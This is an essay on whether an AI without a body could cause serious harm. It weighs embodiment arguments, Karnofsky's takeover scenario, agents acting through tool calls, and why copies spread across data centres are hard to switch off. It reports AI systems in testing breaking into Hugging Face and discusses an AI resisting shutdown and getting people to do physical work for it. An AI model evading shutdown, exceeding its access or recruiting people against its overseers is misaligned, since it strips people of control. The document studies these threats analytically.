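# Can an AI without a body act in the world? Embodiment, networks and the off-switch

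## The claim that an AI without a body is harmless

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that run on computers in large data centres. People use them through a phone or a browser and get back text, images or computer code. For more than a decade, some researchers have warned that future programs of this kind could escape human control and cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. A common reply is that a program cannot pick anything up, that it sits in a building somebody else owns, and that someone can switch it off if it misbehaves.

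The dispute intensified again in September 2026. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), traces this to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and thinks that the industry imposed the extinction story on the public. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) points instead to several executives who had endorsed slowing the technology down. Most experts place the danger in the future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. The report came out in February, five months before AI systems being tested by the company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios lists gaining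 access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown among the abilities that would have to improve a great deal for a loss of control to occur. People who think an AI is harmless because it has no hands and can be unplugged expect both abilities to stay out of reach.

### Four premises

That reply contains four claims, which stand or fall on different evidence:

1. Full intelligence requires a body.
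2. A system without a body cannot change the physical world.
3. The system runs on machines that people own and maintain.
4. People can therefore stop it in time.

The conclusion is that an AI system without a body can do no serious harm. Each premise has a crude version that is easy to refute, but a careful defender would mean a better one.

Premise 1 draws on research in embodied cognition, the view that thinking grows out of perceiving and moving. On this view, a program trained on text has learned from descriptions of the world without perceiving it or moving in it. It may pass exams and still lack the practical understanding that a long hostile plan would require.

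Premise 2 is stronger as a claim about power than as a claim that software cannot touch things. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, argued in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023) that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. Lee's example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it, rather than building the bomb himself. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and in 1945 President Truman, who was not a physicist, decided how to use the result.

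Hardly anyone disputes premise 3. Services that look automatic to customers depend on large staffs who fix things as they break. Lee writes that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would quickly stop working, along with any AI connected to it.

Premise 4 requires the defender to claim that somebody will notice the trouble, reach an off-switch and use it before the serious harm is done. An off-switch here means any way people can stop a running AI system, from revoking its access to cutting its power. Lee was confident of this claim in 2023 because an AI would need its human caretakers until capable robots replaced them, which he expected to take decades.

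The four premises do not make a single chain. Their logical form is:

(P1 or P2 or (P3 and P4)) ⇒ no serious harm

Premise 1 alone would be enough to show that an AI without a body is harmless, and so would premise 2. Premises 3 and 4 together add that, even if a system were fully intelligent and able to act at a distance, people could still be safe because they can switch it off. Refuting premise 2 is therefore not enough to show that a disembodied system could be dangerous. A critic also has to refute premise 1 and at least one of premises 3 and 4.

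Some of these steps also depend on assumptions that defenders seldom state. Premise 1 protects people only if causing serious harm requires full intelligence. A computer worm has no intelligence, yet in 2010 one slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. Defenders can answer that people built and aimed that worm, and that a machine acting on its own would need much more intelligence. Even then, the protection may not last, because engineers can give an AI a body if intelligence turns out to need one. Premise 2 overlooks theft and blackmail, which can do damage without moving any object. The "therefore" in premise 4 assumes that a machine's owner knows what is running on it and can turn it off without serious loss, and neither is guaranteed.

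### Who argues what

Few people defend all four premises at once. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then led AI research at Meta, relied on the fallback at a press event in 2023, saying that AI would "run on a data center somewhere with an off switch" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The essayist Venkatesh Rao came closest to premise 1 in Contraptions' *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He argued that special fears of AI make sense only for an entity with experiences of its own, and that the systems then in development did not qualify, whatever their computing power. Lee's later article in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously but calls its supposed power over the physical world the weakest part of the case for catastrophe. Steckler once commanded a company in the US military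 and was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and vehicles. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Lee's later article criticizes, argue against premise 2 in an online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* They write that an AI with an internet connection can do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer, and that crime bosses have run their empires from prison.

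Besides discussing the off-switch, LeCun has warned about how AI systems produce actions. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun, by then executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, said that producing an action without being able to predict what it will lead to is a very bad method, and possibly a dangerous one. This warning makes sense only if software can act.

Researchers who found the September scenarios overblown stressed that an AI's plan leads to harm only through access to equipment, money, computer systems or people, according to IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this point, but they dispute how hard that access is to get. In their view, paying, tricking or simply asking a user would often be enough.

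### Karnofsky's other planet

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky offers a comparison that is almost enough on its own to test premise 2. He imagines a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, comparable in size to Earth's and growing fast, who want to bring down civilisation here but can reach it only through the internet. Karnofsky argues that people on Earth should worry about them, and so should also worry about an equally large set of disembodied AIs.

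Karnofsky assumes an AI with no superhuman powers, one that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do. The danger in his argument comes from the number of copies. He estimates that whoever builds the first such system could use the computing power that went into creating it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

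The strangers have bodies, but they can't use them on Earth. If they are alarming anyway, then the lack of a usable body does not make a system harmless, and to that extent the comparison succeeds. But Karnofsky stipulates that the strangers are hostile and puts off the question of why an AI would be. The strangers also have their own power stations on their own planet, so people on Earth could only cut the connection, whereas an AI system runs on machines that humans control. The comparison is therefore relevant to premise 2 but hardly to the fallback, which Karnofsky discusses separately. He grants that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for hostile AIs, but doubts that it would hold back a large population of them.

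### Three meanings of "disembodied"

People who call AI disembodied may mean that it is immaterial, that it has no sensors or limbs, or that it has no single location. The argument that a disembodied AI is harmless depends on different meanings at different points.

An AI system without a body is still physical. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) notes that these systems run on racks of computers and depend on a physical communications network to reach their users. Mathematically, a trained model is a very long formula. It produces an output only when hardware stores its numbers and carries out the arithmetic, which takes time, uses electricity and gives off heat. This hardware, with its electricity and cooling, is the program's physical substrate, without which there is at most a stored copy.

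Shanahan, who works at Imperial College London, does call AI systems disembodied, but in a narrower sense. Humans and other animals perceive and act through a confined body, in continuous time and in a lasting world spread out in space, and a language model does not. One sign of the difference is that the model produces its output in small separate steps, and an operator can pause it between any two of them, for a second or a year, without changing the final text. A child can't pause halfway through catching a ball, because the ball keeps moving.

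Shanahan's account deals with chat systems of early 2024 and sets aside image input and tool use. Many current systems have both, so their lack of sensors and limbs has become a matter of degree. A phone's camera can supply a picture, and a networked machine can turn a motor. These systems still lack a single body from which they perceive and act.

The process that answers a user may be spread over several racks in one or more distant data centres, and it may be serving many other users at the same time. Shanahan asks what the word "I" could refer to when a chatbot produces it, and finds several candidates: the underlying model, the running process, the instance that serves one user, or a single conversation. He is interested in selfhood, but the same ambiguity complicates any proposal to switch "it" off. The process keeps running after a conversation ends, and the model remains on file even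 if the process is halted. Since a conversation consists of a transcript and a program, an operator can also copy the transcript and continue it with a different model.

Premises 1 and 2 depend on the AI having no sensors or limbs. Premise 3 requires the AI to be material, since an immaterial thing can't be unplugged. Premise 4 is harder to defend if the system isn't in one place. Someone who treats an AI as immaterial and therefore harmless, then offers to unplug it, is using "without a body" in two incompatible senses. The useful sense for judging danger is that the system runs on physical machines but has no body with sensors and moving parts.

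### From a phone to a data centre and out again

Suppose someone in Manchester types "Send flowers to my sister in Lisbon tomorrow, for under forty euros" into a phone. The phone sends the text by radio to a mast or a home router, and fibre-optic cables carry it to a data centre that may be in another country. An ordinary server there checks the user's account and passes the text to a group of machines that hold the model.

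Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The machines have already loaded the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model and that anyone with access can copy like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a hard disk from a high-street shop. It does not fit in the fast memory of one AI chip, which typically holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so the operator divides the weights among several chips and links them together. The chips supply what the industry calls compute, or processing capacity. They pass the tokens through the weights, largely by multiplying big tables of numbers, and arrive at a probability for every token that might come next:

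P(next token | all tokens so far, weights)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the chips repeat the calculation for the next token. None of these steps has affected any flowers yet.

A simple chat program would now send the finished text back to the phone. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs carry out steps such as sending messages or running code. Its developers have put a description of the available tools before the user's request. In this case the model outputs a tool call, which is a line in an agreed format with the name of a florist's ordering service, the address, the date and the price limit. A separate, ordinary program reads the line, checks whether the user has allowed purchases, and sends the order to the florist's computer. The program adds the florist's reply to the conversation as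 text, and the model runs again, perhaps to try another shop because the first is closed on Mondays. The next morning, a florist in Lisbon makes a bouquet and a courier delivers it.

The weights stayed where they were throughout. The chips produced text, a program treated the text as an instruction, and people did the physical work. A channel is any route by which a program's output changes something outside the computer, such as a hired person, a payment or a computer-controlled machine.

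The user could have stopped this order by refusing the purchase, the AI company by blocking the account or withdrawing the tool, the florist by declining it, and staff at the data centre by cutting the power. But they work for different organisations, possibly in different countries, and few of them see the whole transaction. They also have to act in time, because if staff cut the power after the florist has accepted the order, the model stops but the flowers still arrive.

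### Training and serving

Running a trained model to produce outputs, as in the flower order, is called serving. Training is the earlier process that produces the weights. It starts from more or less random numbers. The computers take a stretch of text, calculate a prediction for each next token, measure how far off the prediction was, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

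new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

They repeat this over trillions of tokens, and in later stages developers also reward good answers and completed tasks. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips weeks or months. The chips must coordinate closely because each round of adjustments uses results from all of them. Once training ends, the company can copy the file to any site with suitable machines and run each copy independently.

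As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, and running it takes about two for each token of output. The compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could generate about 45 trillion. A copy that writes ten tokens a second nonstop produces about 315 million a year, so the training compute could run about 140,000 copies for a year. This estimate leaves out the later stages of training and the compute needed to read long inputs, and is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

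Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies is over a thousand times the lower estimate of 140,000. He took his figures from a forecasting framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training the first human-level system costs far more relative to running it. The number of AIs is therefore the least certain part of his comparison to the population of another planet. A group of 140,000 tireless remote workers would be the size of one very large technology company's staff, far short of a rival civilisation. Karnofsky would answer that the initial number could grow, since AIs could earn money from well-paid work and rent more hardware.

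For premise 4, the physical difference between training a model and running it matters more than the number of copies. A large training run is conspicuous because thousands of chips draw power together for months, and its owner can halt it by stopping one cluster. A model in service may need only a few linked chips per copy. To stop it altogether, people have to find every set of machines that holds a copy.

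## Whether intelligence requires a body

Defenders of premise 1, that full intelligence requires a body, hold either a strong or a moderate thesis. The strong thesis is that a system without a body cannot be intelligent at all. The moderate thesis is that a body supplies some abilities that text does not. Only the strong thesis would by itself settle whether an AI without a body could be dangerous, since a system that lacks some abilities may still have enough others to do serious harm.

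The best-known arguments that intelligence requires a body appeared between 1972 and 1991, when most AI programs followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Some of these criticisms apply only to such programs, but others apply equally to language models.

### Skill, rules and ping-pong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), started from an oddity. Computers were good at logic, supposedly the highest human faculty, and bad at things that animals manage. His explanation runs as follows:

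1. All intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns, such as a spoken word or a dangerous position in chess.
2. People recognise a complex pattern by expecting a rough whole, and the whole settles what the parts mean.
3. This kind of expectation is a bodily skill, like dancing or driving.
4. A digital computer can only start from separate, fully specified details and combine them by rules.
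5. A digital computer therefore cannot be generally intelligent.

Dreyfus supports the second step with everyday cases. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who sips milk expecting water tastes neither at first, because the expectation has to change before the taste makes sense.

Giving the computer a body would not have satisfied Dreyfus. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was then building a computer-controlled arm, and Dreyfus thought it would fail for the same reason. People have a feel for where they can reach, but the programmer had to calculate every movement, and in ping-pong the calculation has to finish before the ball arrives. Seymour Papert (1968) had already made fun of an earlier version of the ping-pong argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert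 L. Dreyfus*. Evidence for Papert's side took a long time to arrive, but in 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people, although it lost to all the advanced players.

The best reply to Dreyfus is that step 4 is false. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin making a machine that types out what it hears, and that further progress was unlikely. Phones now transcribe speech routinely, using programs that learned from recordings rather than from a linguist's rules. Inside a language model, the numbers that stand for a word change with the words around it, so the model treats "bank" differently near "river" and near "loan". The whole passage helps settle the meaning of each part, on a digital computer with no body. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not be enough, but digital computers can also learn from examples.

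In his later book, *Mind Over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus clarified that he thought a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body and a society more or less like ours, not that AI was impossible. That may well be true of human-like intelligence, but a system could be quite unlike a human being and still be very good at getting things done.

### Robots without maps

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, because evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move around, and very little time after that to add language and expert knowledge. His robots linked sensors to motors through simple layers of control and found their way around offices without a central map, which suggested that much competent behaviour needs no internal description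 of the world. He thought that programs that reasoned about descriptions prepared by people had skipped the hard part. He concluded that intelligence arises from coupling sensors and motors to the world, and that researchers should start by building that coupling.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for this programme. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, rather than a toy world built for the program being tested, and experiments in it cost far less than experiments with robots. Today's AI agents fit this description well. An agent that runs code, reads the error message and tries something else is acting on its environment and adjusting to the result.

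Brooks was largely right that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence. But his conclusion follows only if the other abilities depend on them, and the order in which these abilities evolved doesn't show that. Engineers have built machines with fluent language and expert knowledge that could not pick up a cup.

### Dictionaries and grounding

The argument that has lasted best comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Imagine trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to other entries, and none of them leads to a horse or a glass of water. Grounding is whatever ties a system's symbols to the things they are about, and the dictionary has none. Harnad's reasoning can be put in three steps:

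1. Symbols that connect only to other symbols mean nothing to the system that uses them; their meaning comes from the people who read them.
2. A system gets beyond symbols only if it can pick out the things they stand for, through senses and movement.
3. A system that has only text therefore does not understand what it produces.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, applies this to language models. A model trained on text learns that "fire" turns up near "heat", "danger" and "smoke", but it has never encountered a fire. On Bakshi's account, Harnad replies that training on pictures as well merely replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image one. Harnad's own *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, holds that language models completely lack grounding in the senses and movement. To explain why they do so well anyway, he suggests that language on a very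 large scale has constraints of its own which help to make the output coherent. This is a large concession on the question of danger, because a program can work and a letter can persuade even if the system that wrote them doesn't understand them.

Critics have attacked both premises. Some philosophers reject the first, arguing that the internal states of a text-only model can refer to things in the world because the people who wrote the text were describing them. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the theoretical dispute as open and recommends looking for measurable differences between grounded and ungrounded systems. The second premise is weaker. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that even within the research programme that takes grounding most seriously, the body is only one source of it, along with the particular situation and the regularities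 of the environment.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, build a full argument on this gap. They take five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties which, they say, would satisfy all five. Then they ask what each property needs:

- Motivation needs a ranking of some states as better than others. Symbols alone do not supply one, so it has to come from something outside them.
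- Prediction needs no grounding at all, as language models show by predicting text.
- An understanding of causes needs interaction, in which an agent acts and observes what changes. The environment must have consistent rules but need not be physical.
- Learning from experience needs a way to value outcomes and a way to find better ones. Programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go had both, in environments made of software.

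Three of the four need grounding, and none needs a body. Ma and Narayanan give the example of a language model on a server, with files for memory, tools and internet access, that is told to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or small software products, compare what each brings in, and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human follows the model's instructions to move money and pass identity checks, but the model has to come up with all the ideas.

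The argument depends heavily on its definitions. None of the four properties mentions a body, so unsurprisingly none requires one, and Ma and Narayanan accept that other definitions could lead to a different conclusion. Their example also relies on free computing power and a helper who has a body. Still, the example is hard to dismiss. Someone who insists that such a system isn't intelligent has to say what it would fail to do, and in the example it can already make money.

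### Living bodies

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that embodiment takes more than sensors and motors. They held that what a creature perceives depends on what it can do, and that a mind does not just build a picture of a ready-made world. They discuss an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein on kittens raised in the dark. In the light, some kittens walked about while pulling others in a basket, so both groups saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked later behaved normally, but those that had been pulled bumped into things as if blind.

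Varela had earlier worked with the biologist Humberto Maturana on a theory of living things as systems that continually produce their own parts. They regarded living as a process of cognition. Enactivists build on these ideas to argue that cognition is the activity by which a living body keeps itself going and makes sense of its surroundings. They conclude that a computer program does not think, because it has no such body to keep going.

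Ma and Narayanan answer that every known intelligent agent has been an organism, but this doesn't mean that an intelligent agent must be one. Survival is a difficult, long-term goal in a changing environment, and intelligence helps to achieve it. A similarly difficult goal in a rich enough digital environment might require intelligence just as much. An enactivist can object that such a goal would belong to the programmer, not to the system. There is evidence that the body's stake matters in people. Bakshi notes that patients who can still reason logically but have lost access to certain bodily signals make systematically poor decisions.

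Even if enactivists are right that a program has no mind or goals of its own, its actions can still harm people. On their theory, a machine that really did have to keep itself going would be closer to having a mind, but it might also be less safe, because it would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Software and the machine that interprets it

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) makes a different argument against the idea of a software mind. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind steered the body through a gland in the brain. Bennett thinks that AI researchers repeat this mistake when they treat intelligent software as something that exists apart from hardware. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it. For example, a machine that reads decimal interprets the digits "11" as eleven, while one that reads binary interprets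 them as three.

In Bennett's informal notation, f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the system pursues its goals. What matters is how well the whole arrangement does:

performance = f₃(f₂(f₁))

A statement about how intelligent f₁ is on its own is therefore incomplete, roughly as "this key is good at opening" is incomplete unless it names a lock.

His main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected result. An explanation is simple if a short program can produce the observations, and the program's length depends on the machine that runs it. The choice of machine hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, since it changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but it matters a great deal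 for an agent that also acts. Jan Leike and AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, showed in 2015 that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent only relative to a chosen machine.

Bennett's alternative treats the mind as part of the environment. Any physical system can represent a task only in a finite vocabulary of states, and the best learner chooses the least restrictive policy that fits its examples. This gives an upper bound on intelligence that no finite system can reach. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will be "safer, but more limited, than has been theorised".

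The first half of this is a useful correction because it rules out an intelligence that exists without any machinery. It therefore supports premise 3, on which the AI runs on hardware that people own, but gives little support to premise 1. The systems that worry people are particular weights on particular chips with particular connections, so all three terms in f₃(f₂(f₁)) are specified, and anyone can measure how well the combination performs. In practice f₂ also varies very little, because ordinary computers can all carry out the same calculations, and a company can move a model between data centres without noticeably changing how clever it is.

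The claim about safety does not follow from the upper bound either. The bound shows that real systems fall short of an unattainable ideal, but so do human brains, which are also finite. The danger depends on how far above human ability a machine could get before its hardware stopped it, which the theorem does not establish.

### What models learn from words

Language models allow a test of part of this dispute, because engineers can train them on huge amounts of text without any bodily experience. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five covered movement, such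 as how much they experience it through actions of the hand or torso.

Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. People disagree about such ratings, so for each model and scale, they tested whether the model's ratings were detectably further from one person's than a second person's ratings would be.

| Type of scale | Comparisons in which the model was not detectably further away |
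|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 alone produced all six of the sensory and motor matches. Unlike GPT-3.5, it had trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to vision, and the strength of that tie accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26% when Gemini, which had also trained on images, was compared with the text-only PaLM. The two generations differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. The pattern fits the moderate thesis that text conveys feelings and abstractions well, smells and textures less well, and movement worst. One likely reason is that people seldom write about what their muscles are doing.

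However, text carries more information about bodily experience than one might expect. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people with little or no sight from birth understood colour words much as sighted people do. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, GPT-4 reproduced the broad structure of human sensorimotor ratings, including which senses tend to go together, but it captured some finer effects only weakly.

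In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which are old by the standards of late 2026. They asked each model to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, feelings, social life, and word association. Then they calculated how well each model's mix of answers tracked the human mix from word to word. Two groups of people reach a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model reached 0.38, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. All of them relied too heavily on word association and mentioned feelings too rarely.

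The result changed when the researchers directly asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to sound or to emotion. The best model reached 0.76 against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87, and here larger models did better. So the models have much of the information but do not use it unprompted as people do. The lack of a body may be part of the reason. But models trained only on raw text, the first stage of training, were somewhat closer to people, so the later training that turns a model into an assistant is also part of the reason.

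These numbers measure how closely a model's concepts resemble a person's, not what the model can do with them. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.30 on the listing task, although it was one of the strongest systems available when the researchers ran the test. A low score on that task is evidence that the models are unlike people, but it isn't evidence that they are weak.

### A proof and a hand

Mathematics gives a better idea of how far ability can go without a body. On 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

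The conjecture concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. Choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, and multiply them together. Do this for every possible choice and add up the products. The total is called the permanent. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below:

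permanent = ad + bc

determinant = ad − bc

With 20 rows, there are about 2.4 billion billion products to add up. First-year students learn a shortcut for the determinant that takes a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a shortcut for the permanent or been able to prove that there wasn't one. The new proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

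In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (January 2025), Mumuni and Mumuni called the abilities of language models "superficial and brittle" and listed embodiment among the things the models need for human-level intelligence. Less than two years later, "superficial and brittle" does not describe a system that solves a problem specialists had failed to solve for over four decades.

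A defender of the strong thesis has two possible replies. The first is that proving something is not the same as understanding it. Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners make a related point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but regard solutions as a proxy for understanding, which they see as the real aim. This is a serious point about the purpose of mathematics, but it doesn't protect anyone from a system that can solve the problem in front of it.

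One could also defend the need for a body by arguing that the models borrowed their intelligence from people who have bodies. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract ideas out of physical experience, for example by thinking of understanding as grasping and of "more" as "up". On this view, a model trained on human writing learns concepts that only creatures with bodies could have invented. This may be correct, but it would mean only that bodies were needed at some point in the history of the concepts, and a system that learns them from human writing could use them without having a body.

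Mathematics is a favourable case. The rules are exact, the literature is enormous, and a checker can tell whether an answer is correct. Handling objects has almost none of these advantages. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that chess is easier for computers than the things a toddler can do, and in January 2026 Ma and Narayanan still described this as a problem for AI. Robots do well in factories, where every part arrives in the expected place. Kitchens and building sites are much harder, because objects slip, bend and block each other from view.

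The main recent advance is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Bakshi describes two from 2024, OpenVLA and π0. Engineers start with a model trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of real robots at work. Simulated practice is cheaper, but skills learned in simulation carry over imperfectly, since no simulator fully captures the friction and give of real objects. Bakshi objects that this order of training is backwards, since a child handles cups before learning the word "cup". The order is as Bakshi describes, but it counts against the strong thesis, because if concepts learned from text and pictures help a robot control an arm, those concepts had some value before the model had a body.

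Part of the difficulty is that nobody has written the relevant knowledge down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, the sort a person uses to ride a bicycle but can't put into words. Ma and Narayanan answer that a computer can record a continuous signal without loss if it samples the signal at more than twice its highest frequency, which is how a compact disc stores music. Digital data can therefore hold such knowledge, but somebody still has to collect it, and no collection of data on grip and pressure compares with the text on the internet. Ma and Narayanan admit that a body may be the only practical way to acquire a feel for physical things.

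### The strong thesis and the moderate one

The strong thesis is false if intelligence means the ability to solve difficult problems. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is a clear counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. The thesis can still be held as a definition on which only living or human-like creatures count as intelligent, and Dreyfus's later position and enactivism both come close to this. Such a definition may be right about minds, but it doesn't imply that a system is harmless, because harm depends on what the system does.

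The moderate thesis is probably true. Bakshi defends a version of it, that bodily experience provides "cognitive structures not achievable through linguistic training alone", and says that the strong thesis goes beyond the available evidence. But Bakshi also lists embodiment among the properties that any general intelligence must have, which is the strong thesis. Without that entry, the position fits the evidence well. Models trained mainly on text do worse on movement than on anything else in the ratings, and robots handle physical tasks less well than programs handle mathematics.

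How much safety these gaps provide depends on the AI's plan. They would hinder a plan that needed delicate work in an unfamiliar workshop, but mostly not one that needed software, money or persuasion. The gaps are also shrinking as engineers add cameras and robot data to the training, and they matter less if the system can get a person to do the delicate work.

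## Whether acting requires a body

Getting a person to do delicate work is itself an action, but some well-known ideas in philosophy seem to imply that a thing without a body cannot act at all. If that is right, premise 2 is true as a matter of logic, whatever tools engineers connect to a model.

### Elisabeth's question

On 6 May 1643 Elisabeth of Bohemia, a 24-year-old princess living in exile in The Hague, wrote to the philosopher René Descartes. He held that the soul is a thinking substance that takes up no space, and she asked how such a thing could make a body move. Her argument, in the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), a modern English version of their letters, runs roughly like this:

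1. How a thing moves depends on how hard something pushes it, in what manner, and with what kind of surface.
2. Pushing requires contact, and only something that takes up space has a surface.
3. The soul takes up no space, so it cannot touch anything.
4. The soul therefore cannot move the body.

Descartes could not simply dismiss the objection about pushing, because he and Elisabeth both accepted a mechanistic physics, as Janssen-Lauret points out in *Elisabeth of Bohemia as a Naturalistic Dualist*. He replied that people find it easy to believe that weight pulls a rock downwards although no surface presses on it, so they already have the idea of something that moves a body without pushing it. Elisabeth noticed that Descartes himself thought this account of weight was wrong, and she did not see why it should persuade her of anything about the soul. She wrote that she would sooner grant that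 the soul is material than that an immaterial thing could move a body. In his next letter, Descartes conceded that the human mind can't clearly conceive of soul and body as two things and as one thing at the same time.

Software already has the matter that Elisabeth wanted to give the soul. A stored 1 or 0 is typically an electric charge in a memory cell. When a model produces the line that orders flowers, voltages in one circuit set the voltages in the next, until a transmitter sends pulses of light down a cable. An engineer with the right instruments could follow every step. It is still puzzling how the meaning of a message, as opposed to its voltages, can affect what happens. But the same puzzle arises for nerve cells, so it gives us no more reason to doubt that software can act than to doubt that people can.

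### Basic actions

A more serious argument comes from the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" in 1963 and developed it in *Basic Actions* (1965). A basic action is something an agent does directly, not by doing something else. People turn on a light by pressing a switch, and press the switch by moving a finger, but they normally move the finger directly. Danto defines an action as basic if no other action by the same agent causes it. The entry "basic action" in *A Companion to Metaphysics* rejects that wording but keeps the general idea.

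Donald Davidson argued in *Agency* (1971) that basic actions, which he called primitive, are movements of the body. Together these ideas seem to rule out a bodiless agent:

1. Everything an agent does is a basic action, or something the agent does by means of one.
2. Every basic action is a movement of the agent's body.
3. Something without a body therefore cannot act.

Danto and Davidson were not writing about computers and did not draw this conclusion themselves. They also disagreed about how a basic action relates to what a person does by performing it. For Danto, someone who moves a stone by pushing it performs two actions, and the pushing causes the stone to move. Davidson thought there was only one action in such cases. In his example, a queen moves her hand so that poison runs into the king's ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing more to do to kill him. "She moved her hand"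 and "she killed the king" describe the same event, the second by mentioning its effect. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

Fink (2011), in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, defends Davidson with an example. Suppose that moving my arm causes a separate action, my opening the door, which in turn causes the door to open. Moving my arm was already enough to make the door open, so the door's opening would be caused twice, once directly by the arm movement and once through a redundant action.

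If Davidson is right, even a murderer makes only a small movement in one place, and ordinary causes bring about the death. Distance is then no obstacle to anyone who can start the right chain of causes. Much depends on what counts as a bodily movement. Davidson wanted the phrase to cover standing still and even mental acts such as deciding and computing, though he set these difficult cases aside. Someone who works out 17 × 24 in her head, for example, has done something without moving a limb.

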